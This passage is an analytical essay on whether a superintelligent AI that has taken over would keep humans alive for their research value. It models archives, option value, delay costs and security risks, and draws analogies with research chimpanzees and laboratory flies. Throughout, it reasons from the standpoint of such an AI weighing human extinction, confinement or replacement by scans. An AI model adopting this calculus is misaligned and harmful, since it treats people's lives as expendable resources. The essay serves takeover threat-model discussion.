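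Weitzman also proved that the best plan is "extreme". Noah should give a few species as much protection as he can and the rest as little as possible. Suppose an agent applied this plan to people and was willing to spend a tenth of the resources needed to keep everyone safe. If each person took the same amount to protect, it would fully protect about a tenth of the population, chosen for their differences, and leave the others with whatever chance they had without its help.

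It also wouldn't necessarily help those in the most danger. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019), an obituary post on an economics blog, explains this with Weitzman's comparison of species to libraries that share some of their books. One library has a 99% chance of surviving and the other 1%, and Noah can add one percentage point to either. The unique books in whichever library he helps gain the same one point. But the chance that the shared books survive somewhere rises from 99.01% to 100% if he helps the safer library, and only to 99.02% if he helps the other. For the same reason, the grey crowned crane ranks above the black crowned crane, which is in three times as much danger. The post warns that the example's result could change if some of the model's simplifying assumptions were false.

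One of those assumptions, that every species could survive alone, fits people badly. Courtois, Figuières and Mulier (2014) point out in *Conservation priorities when species interact* that it makes the rule better suited to a zoo or a gene bank than to a wild habitat. They extend the rule to cases where protecting one species helps or harms another. Suppose an agent values a rare craft at 12 and the language its masters teach it in at 10. Each percentage point added to the language's chance of survival adds half a point to the craft's, but protecting the craft doesn't help the language. If protecting either takes the same resources, a unit of protection is worth 12 for the craft and 10 + (0.5 × 12) = 16 for the language, so the language should come first. An agent that reasoned this way would preserve whole communities rather than ten thousand interesting strangers.

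How much diversity a small group would preserve depends on the distances between people. If the eight billion fell into 10,000 types whose members were all alike, one person of each type would preserve all of it. If everybody were equally far from everybody else, 10,000 people would preserve only about one part in 800,000. Weitzman tells critics who dislike his distances to propose better ones, and the agent would have to choose which distances to use. If it counted only differences in how people's minds work, the result would probably be closer to the first case. If it counted every memory, the result would be closer to the second, because studying one person can't tell you what another had for lunch last Tuesday.

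That second way of counting would give the agent little reason to preserve humans. Two recordings of static are also completely unlike each other, so an agent that counted every difference might fill the Ark with static. And if people are unique mostly in the details of their lives, the agent could write those details down instead of preserving the people.

### How large would the archive be?

Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second for human behaviour gives a low estimate. For a life of 80 years,

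80 years × 31.5 million seconds × 10 bits ≈ 25 billion bits ≈ 3 gigabytes

This would fit on a cheap memory card. Complete records of all eight billion people's lives would take up about 25 exabytes (25 billion gigabytes), or roughly 800,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the figure of 10 bits a second as contested and lists other estimates, including about 40 bits a second for conscious processing and about 52 for cognition. These would make the archive four or five times larger, but that increase hardly matters compared with whether the agent records what people do, what they perceive, or how their brains are built.

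The best guide to what archiving a brain would take is a piece of human cortex the size of a grain of sand. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) stained it with heavy metals, set it in resin and cut it into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick. Their electron microscope images of just over one cubic millimetre take up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. The piece contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the connections between neurons. It is roughly a millionth of a whole brain, according to Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*, so images of one brain at the same resolution would take up about 1.4 trillion gigabytes.

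| What the archive contains | One person, in gigabytes | Everyone alive, in exabytes |
|---|---|---|
| A lifetime's behaviour at 10 bits a second | 3 | 25 |
| The same at 50 bits a second | 16 | 125 |
| A list of the connections in the brain | 1.5 million | 12 million |
| Everything the senses take in over a lifetime, at a billion bits a second | 300 million | 2.5 billion |
| Microscope images of the whole brain | 1.4 trillion | 11 trillion |

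Images of a single brain would take up more than fifty times as much storage as a record of the behaviour of everyone alive. A list of the brain's connections would be far smaller, at ten bytes for each of about 150 trillion synapses. Ten bytes is enough to identify the two neurons and record roughly how strongly they are connected.

The agent might be unwise to keep only the list. Shapson-Coe and colleagues' software missed 11% of the synapses that excite other neurons and 35% of those that inhibit them. The neurons that people proofread needed more than 700 corrections each, on average. The agent could find such mistakes later only if it had kept the images. The cortex also came from a woman with epilepsy, and Shapson-Coe and colleagues can't rule out that the illness or her medicines had subtly changed it. An agent that scanned only one brain would have the same problem with anything unusual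 about that person.

Even the images wouldn't need much matter. DNA can store a bit in fewer than fifty atoms. If the agent used a thousand carbon atoms per bit, the images of one brain would weigh about 220 grams. That is far less than a living person, let alone that person's home in one of Turchin's space stations.

As a share of its resources, though, the agent would save very little. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, on Redwood Research's blog, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach, and that keeping people only as running uploads might take about a trillionth. An archive that nobody runs should take even less. So replacing the population with an archive would free at most about a billionth of the agent's resources, and the agent should do this only if the archive was nearly as good as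 the people. One commenter objects that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be a whole galaxy. This objection is fair if the agent would learn as much from its last galaxy as from its first, but that seems unlikely, since by then it would have seen a great many.

### What could it learn from the records?

The 25 exabytes don't exist yet. Most of what people do leaves no trace, and recording an 80-year life takes 80 years. An agent that wanted complete records would have to let people live out their lives, which gives it a reason to keep the population for a few generations. Scanning a brain is quicker, and memories would fill in some of what nobody had recorded. But Shapson-Coe and colleagues' method requires slicing the tissue, so using it on a whole brain would kill the person.

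With a complete archive, the agent could answer many questions that nobody had thought of when the events happened. During the Vietnam War, the American government drew birthdays in a lottery to decide which young men to call up first. Economists later compared the earnings of men with high and low lottery numbers to find out how military service had affected their incomes. Nobody had planned the lottery as an experiment, but it served as one because the numbers were random.

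However, an archive contains only what people did in the situations they were in. Suppose one theory is that people give to strangers because they are kind, and another is that they do it to be thought kind. Suppose also that every gift in the archive was one that somebody else might have noticed. The agent compares the theories using Bayes's rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of these records if people are kind ÷ chance of these records if they want to look kind)

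If both theories predict the recorded gifts equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An agent that started with one bit of uncertainty would still have one bit after reading 25 exabytes of records. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but this uncertainty would remain even with a thousand times as many records of the same kind. An agent with a few hundred living people could settle the question in an afternoon by letting some of them give in complete secrecy.

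An archive is least reliable for questions about conditions that no human has experienced. The agent might want to know whether people who never aged would still marry, or how ambition would change if machines did all the work. It could use the archive to simulate people and ask them, but it couldn't check their answers if no humans were left. It could also store frozen tissue and grow new people to question, but they would grow up among machines and might not be representative of other humans.

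A small group and an archive each make up for much of what the other lacks. The archive could hold the eight billion life stories, the rare genes and the 7,000 languages, none of which a group of 10,000 could preserve in full. The group could take part in new experiments, and the agent could use the results to test its simulations. An agent with both would mainly lack evidence of how a very large society behaves in conditions that have never occurred. That is a real loss if it wants to know how eight billion people will cope with, for example, the end of work. But the agent would have to wait decades to learn this from the population, and would then have only one case.

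### Selling the records

An agent might also keep an archive without wanting to learn anything more from it. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very unlikely that an AI would keep humans alive for the sake of its own history. They suggest that an AI that did care about its history might preserve people's brains "in amber" or store a file describing how their atoms had been arranged, and might occasionally run copies of some people under controlled conditions. They don't regard any of this as a good outcome, and for the population it would differ little from extinction.

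They then tell what they call the most plausible story they know in which humanity lives on after such an AI. The AI keeps records of the people who once lived and sends out probes to collect the energy of every star it can reach. Far away, the probes meet aliens defended by their own superintelligence. Some of the aliens want to buy a copy of Earth's record, and they run the humans in it for their own purposes.

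Turchin also thinks that aliens might pay for information about humans, and hopes this will persuade an AI to spare humanity. But an AI selling this information would probably prefer records to living people. It could send a record at the speed of light and sell it to many civilisations, while living humans are slow to ship and might share the information for free.

Aliens who *cared* about humans would give the AI a stronger reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt lists payment by such aliens among the reasons an AI might do so, and suggests that it could be enough even if only a tiny fraction of those with power elsewhere spent something on this. The AI would have to decide what to do with humans long before it met any aliens, so it would have to guess what they would want. If they would pay 100 units for a living population and nothing for scans, even a small chance of meeting them might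 be enough to save everyone. If they would pay 95 for the scans, because they could bring the people back themselves, the AI would gain only 5 more by keeping people alive, and only if it met them.

The scanned people would have no say in who bought their scans. Their copies might first wake up a billion years after the originals died, in several places at once, and the owners might have altered them. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that the humans in the alien zoo could then debate whether "everyone died" was technically true.

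## Could unknown future questions make the original worth its cost?

An agent with a good archive and a small group of living people could answer nearly every question about humans that it knows how to ask. The strongest reason to preserve everyone else is that the agent may later think of questions it couldn't answer with only the archive and the small group.

Such questions can turn out to matter a great deal. In the 1960s, biologists studying what could live in very hot water found a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring. Some twenty years later, other biologists needed an enzyme that could withstand the repeated heating and cooling they were using to copy DNA. This bacterium had one, and laboratories all over the world came to depend on it. Nobody in 1960 could have guessed that the spring contained something so useful, and anyone who had paved it over would never have known what they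 had lost.

An agent that could eliminate humanity faces a similar choice because, as Turchin points out, it can always kill people later but may not be able to bring them back. It can't list the questions it will have in the future, and keeping humans may take almost none of its resources. Musk gave a rough version of this argument when he told Patel that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain very few robots and lose the chance to see how humanity evolves.

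### The value of waiting

Economists have modeled the choice between destroying a forest or wild valley now and waiting to learn more about its worth (Arrow and Fisher 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*; Henry 1974, *Investment decisions under uncertainty*). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces every uncertain benefit with its average will make too many irreversible decisions, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

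The simplest version of the model, which Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out, has two periods. In the first, the agent either keeps humans or uses their resources for something else. If it uses the resources, it can't change its mind. If it keeps humans, it chooses again in the second period, after learning some fact θ that it didn't know before, such as whether an important question about humans has come up. With B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in each period, the two choices are worth

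use now: B₁(use) + E[B₂(use, θ)]

keep now, choose later: B₁(keep) + E[ max{ B₂(keep, θ), B₂(use, θ) } ]

An agent that expected to learn nothing would have to settle the second period in advance, by comparing averages. Option value is what it gains by choosing after it has learned θ instead:

option value = E[ max{ B₂(keep, θ), B₂(use, θ) } ] − max{ E[B₂(keep, θ)], E[B₂(use, θ)] }

This is never negative, because an agent that has learned θ can still do whatever it would have done without knowing it.

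Suppose, with invented numbers, that the resources humans use would be worth 10 units to the agent in the second period. Humans will be worth 50 units to the agent if an important question about them arises, and nothing otherwise. The chance that such a question arises is 10%.

| Plan for the second period | No important question (90%) | An important question (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the resources | 10 | 10 | 10 |
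| Keep humans whatever happens | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Wait, then choose | 10 | 50 | 14 |

On average, humans are worth only half as much as their resources, so an agent that compared only these averages would get rid of them and expect 10 units. An agent that waits can expect 14, so the option value of waiting is 4 units. It should keep humans through the first period unless using their resources right away would gain it more than that.

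Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, apply the model to a remote mountainside in Mexico where searchers had found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year. Breeders might be able to use it to make corn cheaper to grow. Using partly invented figures, they assume a 25% chance that preserving the land will bring any such benefit. The average future benefit is $763 million from preserving the land and $3.1 billion from developing it. Yet the option value is $328 million, so developing the land is justified only if doing so at once would gain more than that. There can therefore be a good reason to wait even when the thing being preserved will probably turn out to be worthless.

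The model assumes that developing the land has no effect on what the planner learns. This seems roughly right for an agent whose future questions will come from its telescopes, its experiments and whatever it meets in space. But if the agent needed the Earth's resources for this research and exploration, sparing humans would delay the discoveries it was waiting for.

Fisher and Hanemann's proof also covers only a choice between developing everything and developing nothing. This restriction matters because an agent could instead keep ten thousand people and use the resources of the rest, which might preserve most of the option value. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that waiting is the better policy in more cases than economists had recognised, though not for someone who is very unwilling to accept less at one time in exchange for more at another.

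### When is the whole population worth keeping?

The option value of 4 units in the example is the 10% chance of an important question multiplied by the 40 units the agent gains if it still has humans when the question comes up. To find out whether it should keep the whole population, one also has to subtract whatever it could learn from substitutes. It should keep everybody if

p(1 − a)V > c

Here *p* is the chance that important questions about humans arise, *V* is what the answers are worth, *a* is the share of that value the agent could get from substitutes, and *c* is what the agent gives up by keeping the population. *V* and *c* are both fractions of everything the agent could obtain, so we can compare them without knowing what the agent wants.

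Take an agent confined to the solar system, which could obtain all of the Sun's output. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of this, so that is what the agent gives up by letting sunlight reach it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that important questions arise, the answers would be worth a thousandth of everything, and archives and simulations would supply 99% of that value. Then

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 10 million

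which is more than 200 times the cost. The agent should keep humans, although it is 99% sure that it will never need them and has excellent substitutes. But it might do better to keep only a tiny colony, which would answer most of the questions that archives and simulations couldn't.

| Share of the remaining value that a tiny colony supplies | What everyone else adds | Cost of sparing the Earth's sunlight | Does the agent keep everyone? |
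|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 in 10 billion | 4.5 in 10 billion | Yes |
| 99% | 10 in 10 billion | 4.5 in 10 billion | Yes |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10 billion | 4.5 in 10 billion | No |

The answer changes when the colony supplies about 99.55% of the remaining value, so billions of lives would depend on whether its ten thousand people can answer 99% or 99.9% of questions that nobody has asked yet.

Nobody knows *p*, *a* or *V*. Experiments can show how well today's simulations answer today's questions, but *a* concerns the questions that remain after a superintelligence has done its best, which are presumably the ones its substitutes are worst at answering. The Yellowstone bacterium had a use nobody foresaw, but it also suggests that *a* may be small, because all anyone needed was a culture in a test tube.

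*V* is even harder to judge. For it to be a thousandth of everything, an agent that could reach a billion galaxies would have to value the answers as much as a million galaxies. It is hard to imagine any fact about humans being worth that much for its own sake, but a fact that improved everything the agent did could be. If studying humans taught it to deal slightly better with every alien civilisation it met, the benefit would grow with its territory.

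If each of the three numbers could be a hundred times larger or smaller than in the example, the benefit could be anywhere from 1 in 10 trillion to 1 in 10. The agent has to average over these possibilities, and a few large ones can account for most of the average. If it thought there was a 99% chance that the population had nothing more to teach it and a 1% chance that the benefit was 1 in 100,000, the average would again be 1 in 10 million. So uncertainty helps the case for preservation, as long as the agent takes small chances of large benefits seriously and isn't as uncertain about the cost.

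### How much would it give up?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) answers people who think a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else in it. He compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't send it to you just because he is rich. He would have to want to, and his wealth is very little evidence that he does.

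Yudkowsky is right that needing few resources is no reason to do something. But the curiosity argument gives a separate reason to preserve humans, and then the amount of resources needed matters a lot. He also considers whether humans could trade something for their sunlight. Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if it were worth more than that to him and he couldn't get one for less elsewhere. The same is true of information about humans. If *a* is 1, the agent can get all of that information elsewhere, so *V* makes no difference.

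A commenter on the post gives an example much closer to option value. You have inherited a work of art that you don't care for, and it takes up a dollar's worth of space in your home each year. Keeping it might still be sensible, because there is a small chance that somebody will offer a lot of money for it one day.

Another commenter imagines humans begging a future model called GPT-100 to spare the Earth. GPT-100 replies that GPT-99, GPT-98 and every other earlier model would then want an Earth too. This is a fair reply to an appeal to the AI's generosity, which could run out. It has less force against option value, because an agent should keep *everything* that is worth more to it than the resources it takes up, and few things in the solar system are as hard to replace as its only known biosphere. GPT-100 also says that simulations would be far better for its research, since it could run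 them with few resources and set them in 1999, before AI had affected people. This objection is more serious, but it is again a claim about *a*.

Mass may be a better measure of the cost than sunlight. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains most of the nearby mass that an AI could turn into computers. If the agent wanted to take the Sun apart, leaving it to shine for humans would mean giving up nearly all the mass within four light years. But the agent could take the Sun apart and still light the Earth by fusing hydrogen. Keeping the Earth as bright as it is now for a billion years would use only about 4 trillionths of the Sun's mass.

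Keeping the people but not the planet would take even less. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all eight billion people need 800 billion watts, roughly 2 parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Growing food and running machines might take a thousand times as much, but the total would still be only around 2 in a trillion. Turchin's space stations would take less than 1 in 100 billion of the easily available solid matter. Both figures are well below the 1 in 10 billion that the population adds in the last row of the table. So even with a colony that supplies 99.9% of the remaining value, the agent should keep everybody if it can move them off the Earth. But people in space stations would live differently than they do now, and studying them might not answer the same questions.

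For an agent that could leave the solar system, the Earth's sunlight would be a negligible part of what it could obtain, and it would lose far more by starting late. As Soares explains in *But why would the AI kill us?*, the universe is expanding, so distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach, and an agent that develops faster can reach more of them. Sparing humans would therefore cause a permanent loss by delaying the agent, unlike preserving Fisher and Hanemann's mountainside.

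The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. In his reply to Soares, he guessed that avoiding this would slow the AI down by "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt agrees that the delay is probably the main drawback. In his notes for Redwood Research, he estimates a delay of less than a month and thinks it is very likely less than a year.

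How much a month's delay matters depends on the agent's patience. If its opportunities shrank evenly over ten billion years, it would lose about 8 parts in a trillion of them by waiting a month and 1 part in 10 billion by waiting a year. The year's loss would exactly cancel what the population adds in the last row of the table. But if the agent cares 10% less about what it gets for every year it has to wait, a month's delay loses it about 0.8% of the total value, which is some 80,000 times the benefit of 1 in 10 million. Greenblatt accepts that an impatient AI might not spare humans. Such an AI would also care less about questions that come up in a thousand years, so impatience reduces the benefit of preserving humans as well as increasing the loss from delay.

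Competition could have the same effect on a patient agent. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. Being a couple of days faster gains very little for AIs as a whole, but it could win one of them a much larger share of the universe. If sparing humans lowered an AI's share by even one percentage point, no plausible option value would make up for the loss. The AIs could all agree to slow down, but Greenblatt lists a failure to coordinate among the reasons humans might die anyway.

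Greenblatt also considers it possible, though unlikely, that an AI would have a slight reason to keep humans but never get around to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to anything else they are doing. Most families, for example, have something in the attic that they have never sold, though it would be worth an afternoon's work. An AI managing the industry of a whole solar system might be better at this than a family, but the attention this took would be part of *c*.

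### The danger of keeping them

Soares argued that killing people would be easier than stopping them from building a rival superintelligence. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that an AI society could assign several superintelligent police to every human, and estimated that they wouldn't take much more to run than the humans themselves. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion.

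Even so, this danger could easily be the largest part of what the agent gives up by keeping humans. An agent that loses to a rival loses everything, so each extra one-in-a-billion chance of that is equivalent to losing a billionth of everything, more than twice what it gives up in sunlight. If the population is worth a ten-millionth of everything, the agent can accept that risk. But if a colony already supplies 99.9% of the remaining value, everyone else adds only a tenth of a billionth, which is less than the risk, so the agent should keep the colony and get rid of the others. A few thousand people in one place are also much easier to guard.

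An AI that had only just become strong enough to defeat humanity could hardly be sure of its position to within one part in ten million. The dangers of killing people and of sparing them would probably both be far larger than the value of anything it might learn. John Clark Levin argues in a reply to Greenblatt's notes that humans would fight back, and that overpowering them without killing them would probably be harder than killing them. To choose the harder option, an AI would need more than a very slight wish to keep people alive. But mass killing would be risky too because, as Turchin argues, it would provoke resistance. Option value would therefore matter mainly once the AI was secure, and by then many people might already be dead. Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial growth causes human extinction at about 15%, and adds a chance of about 5% that the takeover itself kills everyone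 if growth doesn't. Curiosity could reduce the risk from growth much more than the risk from the takeover.

In the discussion of his post, Soares said it covered only an AI indifferent to humans. Shulman objected that this still left out the value humans might have to such an AI for trade and science. Yudkowsky's post also answers only one argument, so neither post refutes the case from option value. Christiano and Greenblatt don't establish it either. They show that even a weak reason could be enough, whether that reason is option value or slight kindness, but they don't estimate what an agent would learn.

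Option value does have one advantage over slight kindness, because it gives an agent a reason not to improve the humans it preserves. The agent can't tell which of their features its future questions will be about. Soares expects an AI that cared a tiny bit about something like humans to build an optimised facsimile of them, as people who save a forest might also remove whatever they find ugly or cruel in it.

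### Could the agent bring humans back?

So far the argument has treated extinction as irreversible. For an agent with advanced technology, it might not be. The agent could store everyone's DNA and detailed scans of their brains, use their resources for something else, and rebuild them if a question came up that nothing else could answer. Suppose rebuilding them would cost *R*, again as a fraction of everything. When the question arises, an agent without humans can either pay *R* or go without the answer, so keeping them all along saves it only

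p(1 − a) × min(V, R)

where min(V, R) is whichever of the two is smaller. If rebuilding everybody took 1 part in 100 billion, about as much as Turchin's stations, and *p* and 1 − *a* were both still 0.01, keeping them would save the agent 1 part in a million billion. That is less than any of the costs of keeping the whole population. It would be like renting a concert hall for fifty years in case you ever wanted to hold a concert.

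This is a more serious problem for the argument than the sunlight the agent would give up, but it doesn't quite defeat the argument, because some things can't be rebuilt. If the agent killed everyone in 2100 and restored them in 2500, it would have people from 2100, without the four centuries of history they would have lived through. It also couldn't restore anything its scans had missed. An agent can check that an archive contains what it knows it will need, but not what it will need to answer questions it hasn't thought of yet. The best remaining argument for keeping the original is that only the original is certain to be complete. The archive would miss an enormous amount if the agent stored only DNA and grew new people among machines, but it might miss too little to matter if the agent stored whole brains, including every synapse.

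### Would the reason last?

Option value justifies waiting, and an agent that waits can change its mind later. Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the general rule that one should take an irreversible step only when the expected loss from delay exceeds the expected value of what one would learn by waiting. An agent that followed this rule would keep humans for now and continue to reassess whether to keep them longer.

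The case for preserving humans would probably weaken over time. As the agent's models improve, *a* gets closer to 1. As it explores, it also learns which questions matter, and *p* falls if few of them concern humans. Suppose preserving humans for another century is worth 1 in 10 million at first, and this value halves every century. With a cost of 4.5 in 10 billion, the agent should stop preserving them after eight centuries. If the value fell to a tenth of its previous level every century, it should stop after three. An AI that thinks much faster than people might reach that point within a few years.

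Schmidhuber expects something like this. He wrote the line about AIs being fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it" in an essay for Scientific American's *Falling Walls*. The full sentence is less encouraging, because it says that only *some* AIs will stay fascinated, while most will be more interested in the opportunities for robots and software in space. He also notes that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. That fact could support Musk's claim that an AI would gain little by eliminating humanity, but Schmidhuber uses it to help explain why AIs will turn their attention to space.

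Keeping humans could remain valuable if they go on producing new things. Someone who has read every novel in a library may still want to know the authors, because they may write more. If new inventions, religions and ways of living kept the value of each further century above 4.5 in 10 billion, the agent should never stop preserving humans.

The new things would have to be important as well as unpredictable. An oceanographer can't predict the exact shape of the next wave, but she doesn't record every one, because she understands waves well enough for her purposes. Similarly, a superintelligence might know all it wanted to about how religions begin without being able to predict the next one. It would have made most scientific discoveries before humans could, so people would have to surprise it in some other way, perhaps by how they responded to new conditions, such as living for a thousand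 years or settling other planets. An agent curious about this would have a reason to leave people free enough to surprise it, and also a reason to disturb them whenever they became predictable.

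## How do people treat the animals they study, and how would humans kept for study live?

Nobody has observed a superintelligence studying humans, but people have long studied less intelligent animals, and both sides of the dispute cite that record. When Patel said that humans try to understand the universe without spreading chimpanzees through it, Musk replied that people have "made protected zones for chimpanzees" and have chosen not to exterminate them. Patel asked if that was the best humans could hope for. Musk answered that an AI "with the right values" would want to expand human civilisation, so his hope depends on the AI's values rather than its curiosity.

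In 2018 Musk had used the same apes as a warning. He told Axios that humans pushed other primates "into a very small habitat" once humans were much smarter. Those primates now live in zoos or in patches of jungle that are like big cages, he said, and "that's one possible outcome for us". On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that plenty of researchers find fruit flies fascinating, and that this "rarely ends well" for the flies.

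### Wild apes

Musk is right that people could have killed every chimpanzee and didn't, but wild ape numbers have still fallen steeply. The chimpanzee figures below come from *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* (2025) and *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* (2026). The orangutan figures come from an Indonesian government survey described in Xinhua's *Survey shows Sumatran orangutan population decline amid conservation challenges* (2026).

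| Apes | Estimated number | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| All wild chimpanzees | Fewer than 460,000 | Down from 1–2 million; likely to more than halve again in 75 years |
| Western chimpanzees | 52,800 | Down 80% between 1990 and 2014 |
| Sumatran orangutans | 11,694 | Down since 2011 |
| Tapanuli orangutans | 716 | The government calls them severely vulnerable |

*Human-Borne Pathogens* (2022) gives an even lower estimate for chimpanzees, between 172,000 and 300,000. People cleared forest for farms and plantations, dug mines, built roads, hunted chimpanzees for meat and spread diseases to them, but hardly anybody set out to get rid of them. Nationally protected areas cover only 17% of the western chimpanzee's range.

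This has happened even to the chimpanzees that scientists study most closely. In 2019, forty chimpanzee experts with 300 years of field experience between them said they had "all seen our study groups become isolated", according to the Taipei Times (2019). Scientists have followed chimpanzees in Tanzania's Mahale Mountains since the 1960s. The population in the wider region is shrinking by 2.41% a year, according to *Spatio‐temporal changes in chimpanzee density and abundance in the Greater Mahale Ecosystem* (2022), a rate that would halve it every 28 years.

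The decline in chimpanzees is weaker evidence against Musk's view than it looks, because the people who study chimpanzees don't control the forests. Farmers and miners do, and they have other concerns, and many are poor. A superintelligence that was curious about humans would also have the power to preserve them. The decline is better evidence about an AI that has many other goals and only a slight interest in humans. Such an AI might destroy them, or most of them, without deciding to.

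Mountain gorillas are a more hopeful case. Their number has grown from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than a thousand, thanks to armed guards, vets and tourists. Mongabay's *Africa’s monitored wildlife populations declined 80% since 1970, new report says* (2026) also mentions pockets of recovery where people have kept up conservation for decades. In Rwanda a foreign tourist pays $1,500 to spend an hour with gorillas, so tourists' curiosity, in a sense, helps fund their survival. But a tourist could learn more from a good documentary. The $1,500 buys the experience of standing near a living gorilla, and an agent that wanted only information wouldn't pay for that.

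### Why the laboratory chimpanzees retired

In the 1980s American laboratories bred chimpanzees in large numbers, mainly for AIDS research, and then needed far fewer than they had expected. By 1997 the United States had about 1,500 research chimpanzees. The National Research Council's *Chimpanzees in Research* (1997) warned that falling budgets were putting their care at risk. The researchers had become interested in other things while the animals were still there, which is what Alexander fears would happen with humans.

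The National Research Council advised against killing surplus chimpanzees, although that was the cheapest solution, and accepted that somebody would have to pay for the animals for life. Its Institute for Laboratory Animal Research found it "difficult to conceive that our society would accept" a system in which killing them had become the best option. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had already stopped breeding chimpanzees in 1995.

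In *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011), a committee of the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council considered whether science still needed chimpanzees. By then 937 research chimpanzees were left in the United States, and only 53 of the NIH's more than 94,000 projects used them. The committee concluded that most of the biomedical research on chimpanzees didn't need them, because scientists could use other primates, genetically modified mice, cells in dishes, computer models or trials on people. It split evenly on whether developing a hepatitis C vaccine required chimpanzees. It also noted that a new disease might one day require them, which is the option-value argument for keeping some.

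So the critics of the curiosity argument are right that good enough substitutes can remove most of the scientific reason for keeping a species, as happened with chimpanzees. The NIH did not resume breeding them despite the possibility of a new disease. The committee cites an estimate that the federally funded research population would largely cease to exist by 2037.

The animals were kept alive for other reasons after they were no longer useful. A 2000 law had provided for sanctuaries. According to *IOM/NIH*, a campaign page, the NIH decided in June 2013 to retire nearly 90% of its chimpanzees. In 2015 it stopped supporting biomedical research on them, but in 2019 it announced that 44 would stay at Alamogordo in New Mexico (Lincoln Park Zoo's *Zoo Partner Chimp Haven Receives Final Alamogordo Chimps*). Animal welfare groups sued, and in 2022 a judge ruled that the NIH could not legally refuse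 to send them to the sanctuary in Louisiana (ABC News' *Retired research chimps to be moved from New Mexico*). The NIH agreed to move them in November 2024 because, according to Michigan Public (2025), their longtime keepers were about to retire and would have been hard to replace. The last of them arrived in April 2025.

By contrast, laboratories usually kill a mouse when they have finished with it, often to examine its organs. Cost doesn't explain the difference, because a mouse lives for about two years and eats very little, while a captive chimpanzee can live for more than fifty and needs expensive care. Curiosity doesn't explain it either, since the researchers had lost interest in both animals. People care more about chimpanzees, and their laws reflect this. The Animal Welfare Act, the main federal law on laboratory animals, doesn't cover mice bred for research, though the conditions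 of federal grants protect many of them.

One of the committee's criteria for using chimpanzees was that scientists could not ethically do the research on humans. Of the 110 NIH projects it considered from the previous decade, 44 concerned hepatitis, a disease the researchers wanted to cure in people. They used chimpanzees because chimpanzees resemble people and many experiments on people would be unethical. An agent without ethics that wanted to know about humans would not need to study another species in their place.

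### Flies, seeds and frozen cells

Fruit flies come closest to showing the effect of curiosity alone, because almost nobody is fond of them and hardly any law protects them. Alexander is right about the individual flies, but the stock has done very well. In 1910 the biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan found a fly with white eyes instead of red. Hundreds of generations have lived and died since, and laboratories all over the world still keep flies with the same mutation.

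The chimpanzees had the opposite fate. Each retired animal can live out its life, but the research population will die out because nobody breeds it. People protected the individual chimpanzees out of affection, but had maintained the population out of scientific interest. The difference is unpleasant for humans, because a person who hopes to survive would take little comfort in knowing that the species will continue.

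Whether laboratories keep a strain of animals alive has depended partly on how well it can be frozen, and not on affection for the animals. Laboratories kept thousands of strains of fly alive for decades, with staff regularly moving them to fresh food, partly because there was no practical way to freeze them. Mouse sperm and embryos freeze well, so when demand for a strain falls, a laboratory can freeze it and close the living colony. The Jackson Laboratory in Maine, a major supplier of research mice, keeps most of its strains frozen and revives them to order. In 2021 researchers published a simpler method of freezing fly embryos, so laboratories may also replace some of their living fly strains with frozen ones.

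Elsewhere people keep both archives and living populations. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, stores spare seeds for crop collections around the world. In 2015, researchers who had lost access to their collection in Aleppo during the Syrian war withdrew some of these seeds and grew new plants. The Frozen Zoo in San Diego stores cells from more than a thousand kinds of animals. In 2020, scientists used its cells from a black-footed ferret that died in 1988 to produce a clone that had genes the living ferrets had lost.

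They needed a living domestic ferret to carry the clone. The same freezers contain cells of the po'ouli, a Hawaiian bird whose last known member died in 2004, but nobody has managed to turn them back into a bird. The need for living animals is a good practical reason to keep a population alive, but it depends on the technology being primitive. A superintelligence with artificial wombs and detailed brain scans would not have the same reason. People also keep ferrets because they like having them in the world, and they would probably go on doing so even if they could reliably recreate ferrets from frozen cells.

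### Killing the last one to study it

The great auk was a large flightless seabird, once abundant around the North Atlantic. Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk*, found no genetic sign that it was at risk before sailors began killing it intensively around 1500. In their simulations of hunting, which used assumptions that favoured the bird, it could survive losing 9% of its original number every year, but it always died out within 350 years when hunters took 10.5% along with 5% of the eggs.

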